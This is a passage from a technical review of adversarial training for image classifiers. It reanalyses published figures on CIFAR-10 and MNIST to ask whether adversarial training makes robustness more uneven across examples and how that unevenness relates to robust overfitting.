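The constants satisfy βη < ε < η, so an attacker who can shift a feature by ε can reverse the average signal of a non-robust feature but not that of the robust one. The memorisation feature looks robust on the training examples but is non-robust on new ones. With m normal and n hard training examples, adversarial training gives the non-robust features zero weight and divides all the weight between the robust and memorisation features in the ratio m to n.

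Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard training examples raises standard accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. Both accuracies fall on normal test examples. The next table shows these changes for 900 normal training examples, with η = 2, β = 0.25, ε = 1.5 and a classifier offset of 0.5.

| Hard training examples | Hard test examples: standard accuracy | Hard test examples: robust accuracy | Normal test examples: standard accuracy | Normal test examples: robust accuracy |
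|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 96% | 67% |
| 300 | 56% | 36% | 96% | 67% |
| 900 | 65% | 21% | 95% | 65% |

With only 100 hard examples, the memorisation feature has so little weight that the offset determines nearly every prediction on hard test examples. The classifier assigns almost all of them to the same class, so it is right half the time, and the attack hardly ever changes the result. With more hard examples, robust accuracy falls below 50% because the classifier relies on a feature that helps on clean inputs but that an attacker can reverse.

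The theorem depends on several debatable assumptions. The offset must be non-zero and stay constant as n grows, but Lee and colleagues derive the weights without an offset, so nothing in the model determines its value. With an offset of zero, standard and robust accuracy on hard test examples would be 69% and 16% for any number of hard training examples. The formula for robust accuracy also assumes that the attacker can shift only the features an example has. If the attacker could also shift the absent robust feature, robust accuracy under the same weights would rise from practically 0% with 100 hard training examples to about 2% with 900, the opposite of what the theorem states.

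Lee and colleagues tested the assumption about hard examples on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest training images when its training data included them, while a network trained without them scored 0%. This looks like memorisation, but part of the gap arises because the researchers selected the images that networks misclassified most often during training.

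A more informative experiment used only 10,000 training images. Standard accuracy below is measured on unmodified test images, and adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training images | Standard training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

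The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest for standard training, but adversarial training on them gave a robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. At a budget of 2/255, however, it gave 22.54%. Whether an image has robust features therefore depends on the budget, as the condition βη < ε < η implies.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Both changes go in the direction Lee and colleagues expect for typical data. But these figures are averages over all test images, so they do not test the claim about robust accuracy on hard test examples.

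The model is also limited to attacks that work through features in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found other attacks that make little use of those features and instead exploit weaknesses specific to one trained network.

Lee and colleagues' theorems about accuracy compare adversarially trained classifiers with each other, but the same derivation gives the weights for standard training. With the constants above, 100 hard training examples and 100 non-robust features, the average signed ℓ∞ margin after standard training is 0.55 for normal test examples and 0.48 for hard ones. After adversarial training, the averages are 1.80 and 0.05. In this case, adversarial training makes robustness more uneven and gives hard examples a smaller average margin than standard training does. This follows from assuming that hard examples lack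 the robust feature and that standard training relies heavily on non-robust ones. Without non-robust features, the two methods produce the same weights, so with the same offset, each example has the same margin under both.

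## Comparisons of standard and adversarially trained networks

The most direct way to test whether adversarial training makes robustness more uneven is to train two otherwise identical networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, then measure the robustness of both on the same images and compare the spread. A few studies have done this, but none was designed to compare relative spread, so part of the answer has to be calculated from their published figures.

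### Margins on CIFAR-10

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) give the most useful figures in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They tested 100 images, ten from each class, that both networks classify correctly. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The length of the perturbation it found is an upper bound on the margin.

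An appendix lists each network's accuracy at several perturbation lengths. Dividing each of these accuracies by the network's accuracy on unmodified images (95.25% for standard training and 90.83% for adversarial training) gives whole numbers of images. The differences between successive numbers give the distribution of margins.

| ℓ2 margin | Images, standard training | Images, adversarial training |
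|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 46 | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 52 | 7 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 37 |
| Above 2 | 0 | 3 |

The absolute spread of the margins clearly grows with adversarial training. Wherever the margins lie within these ranges, their standard deviation is at most 0.13 for the standard network and at least 0.34 for the adversarially trained one. If the margins are distributed evenly within each range, and the three largest lie between 2 and 2.5, the standard deviations are about 0.08 and 0.59.

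The mean margin grows by a similar factor, from about 0.12 to 0.94. The coefficient of variation is therefore almost the same for both networks, roughly 0.67 after standard training and 0.63 after adversarial training. With 100 images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.06, which is larger than the difference between them. The ranges in the table are also wide, so depending on where the margins fall within them, the coefficient could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 for the standard network and from 0.4 to 0.85 for the adversarially trained one.

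Adversarial training raises the median margin from about 0.11 to 0.84, a factor of 7.6. The next table shows how many images would have margins below each length if training had multiplied every one of the standard network's margins by 7.6, again assuming an even spread within each range.

| ℓ2 length | Images below it if every margin grew 7.6 times | Images below it after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
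| 0.1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 28 |
| 1 | 57 | 60 |
| 2 | 98 | 97 |

The two columns never differ by more than three images, so the adversarially trained network's margins look much like the standard network's margins scaled up. The agreement is less convincing for small margins than for large ones, because the first three predictions depend on how the standard network's 46 smallest margins are spread between 0 and 0.1, and Paiton and colleagues give no accuracies for lengths in that interval. If many of those margins were close to 0.1, the standard network would have a thinner lower tail than assumed in the table, and adversarial training would have made the tail relatively heavier.

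After adversarial training, only 5 of the 100 sampled images have margins of 0.1 or less, compared with 46 before. Those 5 margins are still small relative to the median, at most 12% of it. Given the sample size, such images could plausibly make up anywhere from 2% to 11% of all images that both networks classify correctly.

The comparison leaves out images that only the adversarially trained network misclassifies, which favours that network. If each network's misclassified images are counted as having zero margin, in proportion to its error on unmodified images, the coefficients of variation become about 0.72 for standard training and 0.73 for adversarial training. The slight advantage of adversarial training disappears, but there is still no sign of a large increase in relative spread.

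These totals do not match each image's margin on the standard network with its margin on the adversarially trained one, so individual margins may have grown very unequally even though the distribution as a whole grew almost proportionally.

The spread of margins also varies between datasets. Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurement on 500 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. About 98% of the standard network's margins were below 2. In the adversarially trained network, about 69% were between 2 and 4, and so within a factor of two of each other, and fewer than 1% were above 4. On CIFAR-10, the factor-of-two range in the table with the most images, from 1 to 2, holds only 37% of them.

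### Directions around one image

Paiton and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes boundary distances vary less across directions around the same image. This does not contradict the growth in absolute spread between images.

After finding the shortest successful perturbation for an image, they searched for the shortest one at right angles to it, then for another at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. They then measured the distance to the decision boundary in random directions within the space that these perturbations span. Their distance coefficient is the longest of these distances divided by the longest distance along the original 50 directions. It was consistently smaller for the adversarially trained network.

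Two images can have the same coefficient and very different margins. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 away from one image along every original direction, and the longest distance in the random directions is 0.12. For another image, the two distances are 2 and 2.4. Both images have a coefficient of 1.2, but the second margin is 20 times the first. The histograms that Paiton and colleagues plot for random directions pool the distances from all the images, so a wider histogram could come from bigger differences between images, between directions or both.

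In the adversarially trained network, five images had a successful perturbation no longer than 0.1, but only two had a second one, at right angles to the first, within 0.25. For at least three of the five, the second perturbation was more than 2.5 times as long as the first. These images have very small margins, but an attacker has few ways to exploit them. Scoring robustness by how many perturbations succeed might make them look much more robust than their margins suggest.

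### Margins from DeepFool

An older comparison provides weak evidence that relative spread falls with adversarial training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated margins with DeepFool. This attack approximates the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. They trained small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and measured 1,000 images at a time. For adversarial training, they replaced half the images in each batch with PGD examples.

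For the MNIST network, adversarial training nearly doubled the mean ℓ2 margin. Mickisch and colleagues describe the standard errors as comparable to those under standard training. They calculate the standard error as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. Both networks were tested on 1,000 images, so equal standard errors would mean equal standard deviations. With a mean almost twice as high, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) would then fall by almost half.

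However, Mickisch and colleagues plot the standard errors without giving their values, and even a large difference would be hard to see. If the mean margin were 1 and the standard deviation 0.5, the standard error would be 0.016. Doubling the standard deviation would raise it to 0.032, still a tiny distance on a graph scaled to show the mean. They also explain "comparable" by saying that the standard errors stay fairly stable during training, so the comparison may be about stability over time rather than size.

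Their handling of difficult cases also affects the spread. When DeepFool failed, they added random noise to the image and tried again until it succeeded, which may have produced distances well above the true margin. They also included misclassified images, using the unsigned distance to the boundary. Under both standard and adversarial training, these images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Part of the measured spread therefore comes from the gap between correctly classified and misclassified images, so a change in accuracy can alter the spread even if the margins within each group stay the same.

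*Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) used DeepFool on larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. It reports only mean distances, which don't show how much robustness varies across inputs but give some idea of how far to trust the attack.

| Network and training | Mean ℓ2 distance | Mean ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.179 | 0.0227 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial in ℓ2 | 0.659 | 0.0824 |
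| ResNet-18, adversarial in ℓ∞ | 0.102 | 0.0139 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.170 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial in ℓ2 | 1.373 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial in ℓ∞ | 1.180 | 0.303 |

The ResNet-18 adversarially trained in ℓ∞ has a smaller mean distance than the standard one, even though it classified 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under an ℓ∞ PGD attack and the standard network only 7%. Garaev and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the method, but the problem may lie with PGD. If 57% of images withstood every perturbation up to 8/255, or about 0.031, the mean ℓ∞ margin would be at least 0.57 × 0.031, or 0.018, even if all other margins were zero. The successful perturbations DeepFool found were smaller than that on average. PGD must therefore have missed some successful perturbations, assuming that the test budget was 8/255 and that both tests covered comparable images.

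The ResNet-50 results are more reassuring. Garaev and colleagues found that adversarial training in ℓ2 increased the mean ℓ2 distance by a factor of 8.1. The factor for Paiton and colleagues' data, estimated from the ranges in the table, is 7.7. DeepFool's distances are about 40% to 50% longer for both standard and adversarial training, possibly because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, without looking for a shorter perturbation. An error of the same proportion on every image would not affect the coefficient of variation.

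But DeepFool's errors may not be equally large for both kinds of training. DeepFool uses a linear approximation, which works best when the decision boundary is flat, and Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary is flatter after adversarial training. DeepFool could therefore make larger and more variable errors on standard networks. This would make their margins look more spread out than they are and could hide an increase in relative spread after adversarial training.

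### Adversarial sparsity

The most direct support for the claim seems to come from measurements of adversarial sparsity, which is higher when successful perturbations are harder to find. In 2023 Olivier and Raj measured it for 100 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 with standard training. The standard deviation was 0.144 radians for ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, and 52.8 pixel values for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. They report that the standard deviation was "even larger" for adversarially trained networks and show a histogram for each kind of training, but they don't give its value for those networks.

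The table also includes their published mean scores over 1,000 images for the same type of network. The last column gives the standard deviation that would keep the relative spread unchanged after adversarial training with ten-step PGD.

| Score | Mean, standard training | Coefficient of variation, standard training | Mean, adversarial training | Standard deviation needed for equal relative spread |
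|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 sparsity | 0.180 | 0.80 | 0.553 | 0.44 |
| ℓ∞ sparsity | 56.8 | 0.93 | 277 | 257 |

If the standard deviation in ℓ2 rose from 0.144 to 0.2, the coefficient of variation would still have fallen from 0.80 to 0.36. The reported increase in standard deviation therefore supports only a rise in absolute spread.

If successful perturbations are scattered at random, the ℓ∞ score rises by about one pixel value each time their number halves. If adversarial training removed the same fraction of them around every image, all the scores would therefore rise by the same amount and the standard deviation would not change. An increase in the standard deviation would mean that training removed a larger fraction around some images than around others. For this score, the standard deviation is a better guide than the coefficient of variation to proportional changes in the number of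 successful perturbations.

This reading depends on which images the histogram includes. Olivier and Raj do not state whether it leaves out images without a successful perturbation, as their main results do. The standard network has no such images, since its robust accuracy is 0%, but the adversarially trained ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 67.3% in ℓ2. If the histogram includes all those images at the maximum score of π, that alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 1.2, over eight times the standard network's. If it leaves them out, it describes only the minority of images on which adversarial training failed.

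Misclassified images cause a similar difficulty. Olivier and Raj's algorithm searches for any perturbed image that the network mislabels, so an image that is already misclassified scores close to zero. In ℓ∞, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassifies 19% of unmodified images, and the attack succeeds on 53%, including those. If the sparsity calculation included misclassified images, they would make up about 36% of the images in it. Even if all the others had the same score, the standard deviation would be about 208 pixel values, or four times the standard network's 52.8. The larger spread could therefore reflect lower accuracy on unmodified images rather than greater differences between correctly classified images.

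### Is the unevenness already in the data?

Olivier and Raj also asked whether an image's sparsity in the standard network predicts if the robust network will classify it correctly. They labeled images easy or hard according to whether their sparsity was above or below a threshold, set at the equal error rate, where the proportion of mistakes is the same for both groups. With this threshold, sparsity predicted the robust network's correct classifications with 67% precision. They concluded that sparsity separates images that are easy to learn with a robust decision boundary from harder ones.

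A precision of 67% means that the robust network correctly classifies 67% of the images labelled easy. How much better than chance this is depends on the base rate, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly, which Olivier and Raj do not give for this test. If the base rate was the ℓ2 robust accuracy of 67.3%, choosing images at random would give the same precision, and sparsity would have no predictive value. If it was the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 47.2%, a precision of 67% would correspond to an error rate of about 30%, which is clearly better than chance. If by precision they mean the overall share of correct predictions, the error rate would be 33% whatever the base rate.

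On the more favourable readings, some of the unevenness in the robust network existed before adversarial training. An image surrounded by many successful perturbations in the standard network is more likely to remain vulnerable, perhaps because it resembles another class or has few features that survive an attack. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' view that some images are inherently hard. It is also consistent with margins growing roughly in proportion, so that weak images gain but stay behind the others. However, with an error rate of 30%, many images still do better or worse after adversarial training than expected from their earlier sparsity.

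### Verified robustness distributions

Using complete verification, which avoids the problem of failed attacks, Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly improved the distribution of verified distances in most cases, for both training and test images. This means the distances tended to be larger, but their relative spread could have grown or shrunk.

The log-normal shape that fits most of the standard digit classifiers, but not most of the adversarially trained networks, offers a clue about proportional growth. In a log-normal distribution, the coefficient of variation depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms:

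coefficient of variation = √(exp(σ²) − 1).

Multiplying every margin by a constant c adds ln c to each logarithm, which shifts the distribution of the logarithms without changing σ or the log-normal shape of the margins. So if a standard network's margins are log-normal and the adversarially trained network's are not, adversarial training must have scaled some parts of the distribution by a larger factor than others.

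The change of shape does not show which part of the distribution changed. Margins bunched just above the training budget would break the log-normal pattern and reduce the relative spread, while a group of images with margins left close to zero would break it and increase the spread. A statistical test can also reject a distribution because of a minor departure from it. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), the exact margins of a small digit classifier failed a test for the normal distribution, even though their histogram looked normal.

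Verification is easiest on small networks and simple images, which are the least typical settings for adversarial training today. The verified results therefore cannot confirm or rule out the near-proportional growth in Paiton and colleagues' much larger ResNet-50.

### How much of a margin is chance?

Two networks trained the same way can differ because of the random seed (the number that sets their initial weights and the order of the training images). Researchers who compare one standard network with one adversarially trained network could mistake such differences for an effect of the training method.

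*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines ten small MNIST networks that differ only in their seeds. Their accuracy on unmodified images is almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, a verifier spent up to five minutes per image trying to prove 100 test images safe at several ℓ∞ distances, measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

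The difference of 28.9 points between seeds corresponds to a shift of only roughly 0.001 in the margins, or 14% of their typical size, because the average certified share falls from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, about 30 points for each increase of 0.001. In comparison, adversarial training increased the CIFAR-10 margins nearly eightfold.

The seed also seems to shift the margins of most images in the same direction. If each image passed or failed independently, the standard deviation of the certified share across networks would be at most 5 percentage points. The study split the 100 images into two halves and compared how many each network had certified in each half. At 0.007 the correlation was 98.6%, so a network that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other. A seed that raises or lowers all margins by the same percentage does not change the coefficient of variation.

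The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much chance affects individual images. They split the variation in whether an image passes at 0.007 into three parts:

- **The image, about 43%.** Some images pass more often than others, whatever the seed.
- **The network, about 33%.** Some seeds produce networks that do better on nearly all images.
- **The combination, about 24%.** A particular image does unusually well or badly in a particular network.

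Within a single network, differences between images come only from the image and its combination with the network. On this estimate, nearly two thirds of those differences would persist with a new seed, and the rest are due to chance. The calculation assumes that the two halves vary equally and relies on only ten networks. It also counts an image as failing if the verifier ran out of time, so some of the variation attributed to chance may come from the verifier.

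The balance is much less clear for a second dataset, in which networks decide whether photographs of the Martian surface show frost. The standard deviation of the certified share was smaller, between 4.9 and 11.8 points, but the correlation between the two halves ranged from 31.1% to 83.4% depending on the distance. The persistent share of the differences within one network, calculated the same way, ranges from about 5% to 80%. Ten seeds are too few for a stable estimate when the correlations are this low.

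The study describes no adversarial training, so it cannot show whether chance plays a larger role after such training. Paiton and colleagues provide a limited check. They trained standard and adversarially trained MNIST networks with five seeds each and found that a single image's margin varied less between seeds than margins varied between images within one network. They used this result to justify training only one network of each kind on CIFAR-10. One seed is probably enough to detect an eightfold increase in margins, but not to interpret a difference in relative spread as small as 0.67 versus 0.63.

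## Tracking individual examples during adversarial training

Comparing finished networks shows how uneven their margins are, but not how they became uneven. Measuring the same training images repeatedly during training can show whether robustness rises for all of them or some stay behind. Ding and colleagues tracked margins this way in 2018, and Li and Spratling tracked adversarial vulnerability in 2025. In both studies, the gap between the most and least robust images widened as adversarial training went on. Neither study also tracked a network with standard training, so the widening might not be specific to adversarial training.

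### Margins that stay near zero

Ding and colleagues picked 500 CIFAR-10 training images at random and estimated their ℓ2 margins after every epoch, using 1,000 steps of DDN, a minimum-norm attack. They did this for two networks, one trained with PGD at a budget of 2.5 and the other with MMA, their own method, which adapts the budget to each image's current margin.

Most margins were close to zero at the start, and the average grew in both networks. Under PGD training, however, some margins stayed near zero throughout, while others grew past 2.5, the training budget. At the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under MMA training. Ding and colleagues concluded that PGD training enlarges the margins of easy images, which are already robust enough, and "gives up" on hard ones. This fits their theorem, which guarantees a minimum margin only for images whose margins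 have already reached the budget.

Many of these near-zero margins probably belong to misclassified images, which have a margin of zero under Ding and colleagues' definition. On test images, the PGD network had an error rate of 34.8% and the MMA network 17.9%. If the error rates were the same on the 500 training images, only about 3% of the images in each histogram would be correctly classified with a margin below 0.05. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on their training images, so the real share may be higher. Even so, misclassified images could account for much of the difference between the two histograms.

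The budget of 2.5 is also very demanding. It is five times the budget at which Paiton and colleagues found nearly proportional growth in margins, and only 17.3% of test images withstood perturbations of that size.

### A baseline from finished networks

Ding and colleagues did measure a standard network after training, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, another minimum-norm attack, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They tested PGD-trained networks with different budgets in the same way. The last column of the table divides the interquartile range of the margins by their median. Like the coefficient of variation, this ratio does not change if every margin grows by the same factor.

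| Training | Accuracy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Quartile distance ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| PGD, budget 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| PGD, budget 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.5 |
| PGD, budget 1.5 | 76.0% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 1.9 |
| PGD, budget 2.0 | 71.6% | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.03 | 2.1 |
| PGD, budget 2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 2.4 |

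At a budget of 0.5, relative spread may not have changed, because the published quartiles are rounded and the standard network's ratio could be anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.2. At larger budgets, the increase is clear.

The lower tail, by contrast, shrinks at a moderate budget but grows at a very large one, even in absolute terms. About a quarter of the standard network's test images have margins of 0.05 or less. At a budget of 0.5, this share falls to roughly 13%, estimated from the network's robust accuracy. At 2.5, it is at least 35%, because that many images are misclassified.

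Misclassified images also account for most of the growth in relative spread between budgets. Ding and colleagues' robust accuracies at ℓ2 distances from 0.5 to 2.5 allow a rough estimate of the margins' coefficient of variation, assuming that margins are evenly distributed between successive distances and that the largest lie between 2.5 and 4. If misclassified images are counted as having zero margin, the coefficient rises from about 0.75 at a budget of 0.5 to 1.06 at 2.5. Among correctly classified images alone, it is about 0.62 at both budgets. The larger budget therefore seems to produce many more misclassified images without making the margins of the rest more uneven relative to their mean. But the rest are a selected group, because at the larger budget they exclude a third of all images, probably including most of the hard ones.

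On MNIST, relative spread (the ratio in the last column) falls from 0.48 for the standard network to 0.38 at a budget of 1, then rises to 0.86 at a budget of 4. The lower quartile is above the standard network's 1.19 at every budget, but it peaks at 1.85 at a budget of 2 and drops to 1.38 at a budget of 4.

### Movement of the boundary

A histogram for each epoch shows how many images have small margins, but not whether they are the same images each time.

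*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) comes closer to following individual images by estimating how fast the decision boundary moves relative to each one. During adversarial training, the boundary moved away from some vulnerable images and towards many others, whose margins shrank. Some images therefore become less robust while average robustness improves. Under Ding and colleagues' theorem, this can happen when an image's margin is below the budget.

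Margins can also shrink during standard training. In 2020 Mickisch and colleagues found that the decision boundary moved closer to both training and test images, and kept doing so late in training, when accuracy was hardly changing. Adversarial training could potentially prevent this decline. An image that loses margin during adversarial training might therefore have lost as much or more under standard training. Checking this requires a comparison with a matched network trained the standard way.

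The boundary also moved closer to misclassified images under both kinds of training. For these images, this can be a good sign, because the boundary has to reach an image before the network can classify it correctly.

### Growth of uneven vulnerability

Li and Spratling tracked every example in the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They then used fifty-step PGD to measure adversarial vulnerability, the increase in loss caused by an attack.

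With the usual loss, −ln p, this score is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct class's probability before the attack to its probability after. A vulnerability of 1 means the attack divides that probability by about 2.7, for example from 0.95 to 0.35. A vulnerability of 0 means the attack has no effect, and a negative value means it makes the correct class more likely. Li and Spratling set the threshold for high vulnerability at 1 and for low vulnerability at 0, having observed that attacks affect predictions considerably above 1 and hardly at all below 0.

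The standard deviation of vulnerability rose during training. Mean vulnerability increased among the most vulnerable 10% of images and fell to slightly below zero among the least vulnerable 10%. The numbers of images with vulnerability above 1 and below 0 both increased. Meanwhile, the average adversarial loss on the training set fell. Li and Spratling took this as evidence that training takes the robust shortcut, making some images more vulnerable to make others less so.

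Some of this growth is unavoidable. An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%, so every image has a loss of about 2.3, with or without an attack. Vulnerability therefore starts close to zero for all images, and its standard deviation can only go up.

Vulnerability can also rise simply because the network gets better at classifying the unmodified image. Suppose an image's clean loss falls from 2.0 to 0.2 during training and its loss under attack falls from 2.5 to 1.7. Its vulnerability, the difference between the two losses, triples from 0.5 to 1.5. But the probability of the correct class has risen from 14% to 82% on the clean image and from 8% to 18% on the attacked one, so the network has improved on both but can't yet reliably recognise the image under attack. Images like this would raise the mean vulnerability of the most vulnerable 10% even though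 the network hasn't become worse at classifying them.

Which images fall in the top and bottom 10% can also change from epoch to epoch, so these curves, like the margin histograms, do not follow any one image through training.

Li and Spratling (2023) noted in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, an earlier version of the same work, that the unevenness declined after the second cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update). In the published training schedule, this cut comes after 150 of the 200 epochs. They suggested that a network with enough capacity could eventually fit every training image under attack, which would bring all vulnerabilities close to zero, so the unevenness would be temporary.

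### Margins along the attack direction

Li and Spratling also measured directional margins for the training images, using the most robust version of the network. Their results imply roughly the following distribution.

| Step needed to change the prediction | Share of training images |
|---|---|
| Up to a third of the budget | 5% |
| Between a third of the budget and the full budget | 15% |
| Between one and two times the budget | 30% |
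| More than twice the budget | 36% |
| No step changes it | 14% |

The small values are solid evidence of fragility. At least 5% of the training images are vulnerable to perturbations of about 2.7/255, even though the network has trained on these images with perturbations three times as large.

However, adversarial training does not appear to have left an unusually large share of images with margins far below the median. The median is about twice the budget, so around 20% of the images fall below half the median. In Paiton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 margins, the corresponding shares are about 26% for the standard network and 23% for the adversarially trained one, assuming an even spread within each published range. This comparison is loose because it compares directional margins of training images with estimated margins of test images.

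### Disordered robustness

At the other end of the distribution, the prediction for 14% of the images stayed the same even at the largest step, about 33 times the budget. At that step, a pixel value that the attack had changed by the full 8/255 would move by more than 1, which is the entire range from black to white. The researchers clipped values to this range, so such a pixel value ends up at 0 or 1 regardless of where it started, and little of the original photograph remains. People find the resulting pictures very hard to recognise or meaningless, but the network still gives them the original label, sometimes with more confidence than before.

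Li and Spratling call this "disordered robustness" because they argue that a well-calibrated classifier should respond when a perturbation visibly destroys the object in the picture. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli had previously reported excessive margins in an adversarially trained network, but they measured along directions they computed by attacking a standard network, whereas Li and Spratling found such margins along directions they computed by attacking the robust network itself.

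A more mundane explanation is that the attack chose a bad direction. Li and Spratling plotted the loss around some of these images and found that it falls along the attack direction, so the perturbed image is easier to classify than the clean one. Moving further in that direction may never reach a decision boundary. The 2023 version adds that random directions raised the loss more than the attack direction did, which means the attack failed to find the worst perturbation.

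Li and Spratling argued in 2023 that the images are nevertheless very resistant within the budget, because even the random directions produced only a small loss. This is a weak test, because an image can withstand nearly all random perturbations and still have a small margin. For a linear classifier with equally large weights on all 3,072 pixel values, a step in a random direction typically changes the output only about 1/55 as much as a step of the same length in the worst direction.

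Ding and colleagues' results also suggest that directional margins greatly exaggerate robustness. On their network trained at 8/255, only 12.3% of test images withstood attacks of 16/255, and 0.22% withstood 32/255. Among Li and Spratling's training images, about half survived a step of twice the budget, and 14% survived a step of any size. Training images are normally more robust than test images, and the networks differ, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain such a large gap.

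The 14% therefore show both an oddity in how the network responds to certain patterns and a weakness in the attack, but they do not measure how far these images are from the nearest boundary. The images are probably among the more robust ones, since fifty steps of PGD did not change their labels, but measuring how much more robust they are would require a stronger attack.

### Unevenness under other training methods

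Li and Spratling measured uneven vulnerability in two stronger variants of adversarial training to find out whether it occurs only with the plain version. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also changes the network's weights during training in the direction that raises the loss, so that the network learns to tolerate small changes in them. RST adds 500,000 images labeled by a classifier rather than by people. All three networks are CIFAR-10 classifiers.

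| | Plain adversarial training | With AWP | With extra data (RST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 51.78% | 54.68% | 57.68% |
| Standard deviation of vulnerability | 0.467 | 0.351 | 0.443 |
| Mean of the most vulnerable 10% | 1.527 | 1.120 | 1.378 |
| Mean of the least vulnerable 10% | −0.010 | −0.022 | −0.011 |
| Share with vulnerability of 1 or more | 12.38% | 5.52% | 9.96% |
| Share with vulnerability of 0 or less | 12.14% | 19.74% | 20.87% |

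Both variants reduce the standard deviation, AWP by 25% and extra data by 5%, but neither removes the unevenness. Both also leave more images unharmed by the attack, so their gains are not confined to the most vulnerable images.

With AWP, the standard deviation of vulnerability falls by 25% and the mean of the most vulnerable 10% falls by 27%. This is roughly what would happen if vulnerability fell by about a quarter on every image, so its relative spread may be almost unchanged. Li and Spratling do not report mean vulnerability over all images, so we cannot calculate the coefficient of variation to check this.

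A more even network is not necessarily more robust either. Training with extra data gives the highest robust accuracy of the three, but its standard deviation is much closer to plain adversarial training's than to AWP's. Extra data seems to improve robustness mostly in some way other than making vulnerability more even.

### The link to robust overfitting

Li and Spratling proposed that the robust shortcut explains robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness late in training. On this view, the network lowers its training loss at the expense of robustness on some images. The loss rises steeply around those images, and this steepness carries over to new images.

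As evidence, they fine-tuned a network with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable 10% of images in each batch, which lowered the standard deviation on training images and raised test robustness. They also compared plain adversarial training with ISEAT, their method that smooths the loss most strongly around the most vulnerable images. The next table gives their results for a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. Overfitting is the drop, in percentage points, from the highest robust accuracy during training to the final robust accuracy, and λ is the smoothing strength.

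| Training | Overfitting | Standard deviation of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 5.20 | 0.322 |
| ISEAT, λ = 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.293 |
| ISEAT, λ = 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.278 |
| ISEAT, λ = 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.285 |
| ISEAT, λ = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.200 |

Li and Spratling report that overfitting and the standard deviation both decrease as λ increases. The overall trend supports this, although the standard deviation rises slightly between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.05. But the decreases are not proportional. Moving from plain adversarial training to the weakest version of ISEAT removes 81% of the overfitting but reduces the standard deviation by only 9%. Going from there to the strongest version reduces the standard deviation by another 32% but overfitting by just 0.62 points.

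The large initial drop could also be explained by adversarial weight perturbation, which ISEAT includes at every value of λ. Even its weakest version therefore differs from plain adversarial training in more than how it treats vulnerable images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists this kind of weight smoothing among the established remedies for robust overfitting. We can't tell from the table how much of the drop comes from evening out vulnerability and how much from smoothing the weights.

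Li and Spratling themselves wrote in 2023 that uneven vulnerability is not necessary for robust overfitting. A very large network could fit all its training images perfectly under attack, with almost no vulnerability on any of them, and still fail on new images. Unevenness also declines late in training, when robust overfitting occurs. If unevenness directly determined the amount of overfitting, the two should rise together.

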